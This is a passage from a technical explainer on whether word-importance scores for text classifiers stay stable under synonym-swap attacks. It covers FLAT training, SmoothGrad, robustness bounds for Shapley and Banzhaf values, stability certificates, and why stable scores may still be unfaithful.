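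2. Give each word an importance φ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the word's embedding alone. During training, a random mask keeps the word with probability φ and otherwise blanks it out, so the classifier has to rely mainly on words with a high φ.
3. Train the classifier and the importances together on each original text x and its edited version x′, using the correct label y for both.
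4. Add a penalty whenever a word and its replacement have different importances.
5. Attack the updated classifier, add the new edited texts, and train again. Chen and Ji repeat this three to five times.

For one pair of texts, training minimises

L(x, y) + L(x′, y) − β[H(W) + H(W′)] + γ Σ |φ(xᵢ) − φ(x′ᵢ)|

L is the usual prediction loss, and the last sum covers only the swapped words. H is the entropy of the masks W and W′, which is highest when every φ is 0.5. The entropy term keeps most words near 0.5, while the prediction loss pushes a few informative words towards 1 and some useless ones towards 0. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and its replacement "marvelous" has 0.3, the pair adds 0.6γ to the loss. The finished classifier multiplies each word's embedding by φ instead of drawing random masks.

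### What the training changed

Chen and Ji trained an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN), BERT and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The datasets were short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), news items (AG News) and questions sorted by type (TREC). They used two synonym attacks, Textfooler and PWWS. The table shows their published results, averaged over the four datasets and two attacks. Each cell lists the results for normal training, adversarial training and FLAT, in that order.

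| Model | Accuracy under attack | Kendall's τ, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 27% / 39% / 42% | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.71 |
| CNN | 18% / 27% / 41% | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.74 |
| BERT | 20% / 29% / 36% | 0.39 / 0.36 / 0.47 |
| DeBERTa | 21% / 29% / 36% | 0.70 / 0.68 / 0.74 |

Adversarial training made predictions more robust without making the scores more consistent overall. τ fell in 12 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, rose in 14 and stayed the same in 6. The largest fall was in BERT's τ on news under Textfooler, from 0.39 to 0.25, even though BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 31%. FLAT had the highest τ in all 32 combinations, both with integrated gradients and with LIME. However, LIME's τ never exceeded 0.25 for BERT or DeBERTa, so its rankings remained very unsteady.

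Other findings are also mixed. Adversarial training evidently can help, but developers can't count on it. The adversarially trained BERT that Sinha and colleagues tested had the least stable integrated-gradients scores of their three models. In image recognition, *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) likewise found that networks with robust predictions remained vulnerable to attacks on their heatmaps. Its remedy, training on the attributions themselves, helped somewhat. By contrast, TextAttack, a toolkit for attacking text classifiers, presents a form of adversarial training that takes less computation and, its developers say, can improve interpretability as well as accuracy.

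Chen and Ji ran each setting only once, and their results suggest that this matters. Setting β and γ to zero should make FLAT very close to ordinary adversarial training. For the LSTM on short reviews, however, that version had 8.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.4% for ordinary adversarial training. Full FLAT reached 17.8%, so its 5.4-point lead over adversarial training was not much larger than the 4-point gap between two nearly identical methods. FLAT came first in every combination, which is better evidence than any single difference.

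### Most of the edited texts may have a different label

The consistency figures appear to include pairs whose predicted label flipped. Chen and Ji say they applied integrated gradients to all test examples and their adversarial counterparts, and they mention no filter for unchanged labels. If so, flipped pairs would dominate some of the averages, because on short reviews Textfooler flipped about 95% of the normally trained BERT's correct predictions and 86% of the FLAT version's.

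They also say that they compare scores for corresponding labels and average over the classes. If this means that both heatmaps explain the same class, a label flip doesn't reverse the scores just by changing which class they explain. But the output has still moved a long way, and model B's problem was that its reasons changed while its label stayed the same, which the figures don't measure separately.

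Part of FLAT's advantage may therefore come from having fewer flips. Under PWWS, the CNN on news had an accuracy of 33% and a τ of 0.56 with adversarial training, compared with 71% and 0.91 with FLAT. But for BERT on news under Textfooler, accuracy was nearly the same (31% with adversarial training and 32% with FLAT), while τ was 0.25 and 0.45. Fewer flips can't explain much of that gap in τ. An experimenter could settle the matter by giving every model the same edited texts and comparing τ only on the pairs where all of them kept the label.

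### If the attribution method is also in doubt

Chen and Ji's accuracy results do not depend on attribution. But because they set aside the question of whether attribution methods are reliable, their consistency results show only that two of these methods gave steadier scores for the FLAT models.

FLAT's design gives a reason to expect steadier scores. With a zero baseline, φ becomes a factor in a word's integrated-gradients score, because the classifier multiplies the embedding by φ. A word with a low φ therefore tends to score low in both versions of a text, and most words are the same in both. The classifier itself has changed, since it now gets less from those words whatever surrounds them. But this doesn't show that the later layers combine the remaining words in the same way before and after an edit. Chen and Ji tested how removing the penalty or the entropy term affects accuracy but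 not how it affects consistency, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the steadier scores.

The penalty also depends on the quality of the synonyms. In one of Chen and Ji's examples, the attack changes "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure". After adversarial training, the LSTM still classified the altered sentence as positive, but its most important word changed from "treat" to "is". Chen and Ji count this as an inconsistency. But "cure" is a synonym of "treat" only in the medical sense, and calling an opera film a cure isn't obviously praise. A classifier that reacted equally to both words would have steadier scores but would interpret the sentence less accurately.

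### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad leaves the classifier alone. For N noisy copies of the input, Liu and colleagues describe its scores as the average gradient:

(1/N) Σ ∇f(x + noise)

The earlier function max(x₁, x₂) has a gradient of (1, 0) at the point (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01), so a small edit from the first point to the second swaps the scores. We can reduce this change by averaging the gradient over many copies of each point, with independent Gaussian noise added to both inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, x₁ is the larger input in 53% of the copies of the first point, so the average scores are 0.53 and 0.47. After the edit, they are 0.47 and 0.53. With a standard deviation of 0.01, they would change from 0.76 and 0.24 to 0.24 and 0.76. The noise has to be considerably larger than the edit to keep the scores nearly the same.

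This is a problem for text because noise large enough to cover a synonym may also cover words with other meanings. Averaging also adds sampling error. With 50 copies and the larger noise, the scores at the first point would be in the wrong order about 30% of the time.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) takes the median of the sampled scores instead of the mean. This helps if a few copies produce extreme scores, because those have little effect on the median. It doesn't help in this example, where the score for x₁ is 1 in 53% of copies before the edit and 47% after it. Its median therefore changes from 1 to 0, just as the ordinary gradient does.

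The guarantee for this kind of averaging concerns two measures from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Max-sensitivity is the furthest the scores can move when the input moves by no more than a chosen distance. Infidelity treats the scores a as a forecast of how the output will respond to a change I in the input:

infidelity = average of [I · a − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

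Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, doesn't worsen its infidelity. The result doesn't guarantee that the top word will stay the same after a synonym swap. It also doesn't apply to every amount of smoothing, and Yeh and colleagues recommend restraint.

### How far removal-based scores can move

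Shapley values average over many removals instead of noisy copies, and Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive a limit on how far such scores can move. Suppose that the classifier's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance that its input moves. If a fixed placeholder fills the gaps, the same limit holds for every reduced version of the text. An edit of size Δ therefore changes each of these outputs by at most LΔ. A leave-one-out score or Shapley value is a difference between outputs, or an average of such differences, so it changes by at most 2LΔ. For all n words together,

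‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ ≤ 2√n · L · Δ

The bound depends on how steeply the output changes, whereas the corresponding bounds for gradient methods depend on how steeply the gradient changes. Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness of these attributions "in some sense reduces to model robustness", and they call their bounds conservative. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the formula is informative for probabilities only if LΔ is below 1, and a word swap may be too large for that. The bound also limits the size of a change but not the ranking of words, so the top word can still change.

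Filling the gaps with a language model's suggestions weakens the guarantee. Editing one word can change the suggestions for its neighbours, so the scores can move even if the classifier hardly reacts to the edit. In the formula, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the suggestions change. But realistic suggestions help when the classifier changes instead of the text, because two classifiers that give nearly the same outputs on all realistic texts must then have similar scores. With placeholders, this is guaranteed only if the classifiers also agree on texts full of gaps. Retrained classifiers may not agree on such texts, which is one possible reason their heatmaps differ.

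Averaging helps most when only a few outputs are erratic. Suppose the classifier's output jumps by 0.2 for one version of a 20-word review, in which a single word is missing. That word's leave-one-out score changes by the full 0.2, but its Shapley value changes by only 0.01, because the comparison between the full review and this version makes up one twentieth of the average. Its Banzhaf value would hardly change, because it gives equal weight to every subset of the other words. Lin and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value is the most robust choice in one broad class of methods. However, Banzhaf scores don't necessarily add up to the change in output, and Shapley values are the most robust in a class of methods that requires this.

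Weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, made Shapley values steadier in experiments on wine and image data. It is easy to try on a text classifier, but the size of any benefit there has to be measured.

### What a stability certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that something will not change within stated limits. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) certify a set of selected words, such as the top 25%. They first replace the classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the original's outputs over random masks that keep each word with probability λ. Each word appears in only a fraction λ of the masked copies, so adding or removing it can change a class probability by at most λ.

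If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the label can't change until the number of added or removed words exceeds

(p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = ¼, this is 1.6, so the certificate covers one word. Even with probabilities of 1 and 0, it would cover only two. Lowering λ to ⅛ extends it to three words at the original probabilities, but the classifier then uses only about one word in eight. The guarantee covers restoring other words if the probabilities come from the selected words, and removing unselected words if they come from the full text.

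This guarantee applies to labels. It doesn't rule out a large change in the scores after a synonym swap, because the proof involves neither word swaps nor scores. A case like model B's move from "clever" to "cinema" could occur under a valid certificate.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which may label a text differently from the original classifier. In the earlier negation example, the original gave "The film is not bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Suppose the masks always keep "The film is" and independently keep "not" and "bad" half the time each. The four possible versions have probabilities of 0.80, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.50, which average 0.44, so the smoothed classifier labels the review negative. Masking weakens the joint effect of two words more than the effect of one, because the joint effect occurs only when both words are kept.

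Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid this problem by testing the original classifier. They keep the selected words, restore a random handful of others, and record how often the label stays the same, which they call the stability rate. By a standard statistical bound, 150 random trials are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. If the label never changes, 22 trials are enough to conclude with the same confidence that at most 10% of such additions would change it. These results describe typical additions, and an attacker could still search for exceptions.

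The text experiments used RoBERTa on six collections of labelled tweets. For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had clearly higher stability rates than gradient methods, and all of them beat random selection. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa, so the stability rate is little help in choosing a method for tweets. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least ½, usually raised the stability rate, and accuracy declined more gradually for RoBERTa and an image transformer than for other image networks.

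### Steady scores that say nothing

Jin and colleagues selected 25% of the words at random to test whether smoothing raised the stability rate. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of smoothing, but it means that stability improved for explanations with no information about the classifier. Uninformative attributions can also get the best possible score on each of the other measures. Yeh and colleagues note that an attribution that never changes has the lowest possible sensitivity. Lin and colleagues get perfect robustness by multiplying all the outputs by zero, and Xue and colleagues get it by selecting every word.

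Infidelity can detect such an attribution, but only with suitable tests. The table uses the earlier classifier, which outputs the larger of two word strengths. "Terrific" (0.8) replaces "superb" (1.0), and "moving" (0.9) stays. The distance is how far the pair of scores moves after this replacement. Infidelity is measured on the original text, first with three equally likely removals ("superb", "moving", or both) and then with only the two single removals.

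| Attribution | Before | After | Distance | Infidelity, three removals | Infidelity, single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.0, 0 | 0, 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.270 | 0.405 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.270 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.135 | 0.203 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.205 |
| Always 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.337 | 0.005 |

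Scoring every word 0.5 is perfectly stable and almost as faithful as Shapley values by this measure, because the two words are nearly interchangeable. If the test removes only one word at a time, scoring every word zero also looks almost perfect. Both constant scorings do worse on a second text, "superb film", where "film" has a strength of 0. The Shapley values for this text are 1 and 0, and they have zero infidelity with either set of removals. Always answering 0.5 has an infidelity of 0.167 with three removals, and always answering 0 has an infidelity of 0.5 with single removals. An analyst therefore needs varied texts and removals of several sizes.

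The choice of test also matters because the tests use the scores differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that infidelity uses them to predict how much the model's output will change. Comprehensiveness uses them only to choose which words to remove, so doubling every score leaves comprehensiveness unchanged but can make infidelity much worse.

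Smoothing also changes what the scores describe. Sarpong and Commey describe a tension between fidelity to the classifier at one text and fidelity averaged over the surrounding region. Consistent with this, *Is your explanation stable?* reports that median smoothing slightly lowered the usual faithfulness measures for some methods but greatly raised the paper's own "robust" versions of them. The usual measures matter more to someone who wants to know why a moderation system removed one particular comment. The smoothed scores may suit a developer looking for words that matter across many similar comments.

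*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. It cites Yin and colleagues as evidence that robustness is effective. But in Yin and colleagues' results for BERT on short reviews, the steadiest method was saliency, which had much lower comprehensiveness than LIME. It is safer to judge robustness and faithfulness separately, as *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) does in combining several attributions into one.

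FLAT and weight decay produce a new classifier, so the analyst should repeat the faithfulness tests on it, including the comparison with random words. If only the scores are smoothed, the analyst should test them against the unchanged classifier's outputs for the original text. If the classifier itself is smoothed, the analyst should test the scores against the smoothed version and report its accuracy alongside them. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of input changes and the model's training included changes of that kind. Averages over noisy embeddings or heavily masked texts will often fail the second requirement.

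Training directly on the attributions calls for the most caution. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which people altered networks to produce gradient heatmaps of their choice, or to hide a reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. A penalty on changing heatmaps might likewise train a classifier to keep its heatmap stable even when the words it relies on change. FLAT is less exposed to this risk because it penalises differences in φ, which the classifier uses, rather than in the integrated-gradients or LIME scores that Chen and Ji later measured.
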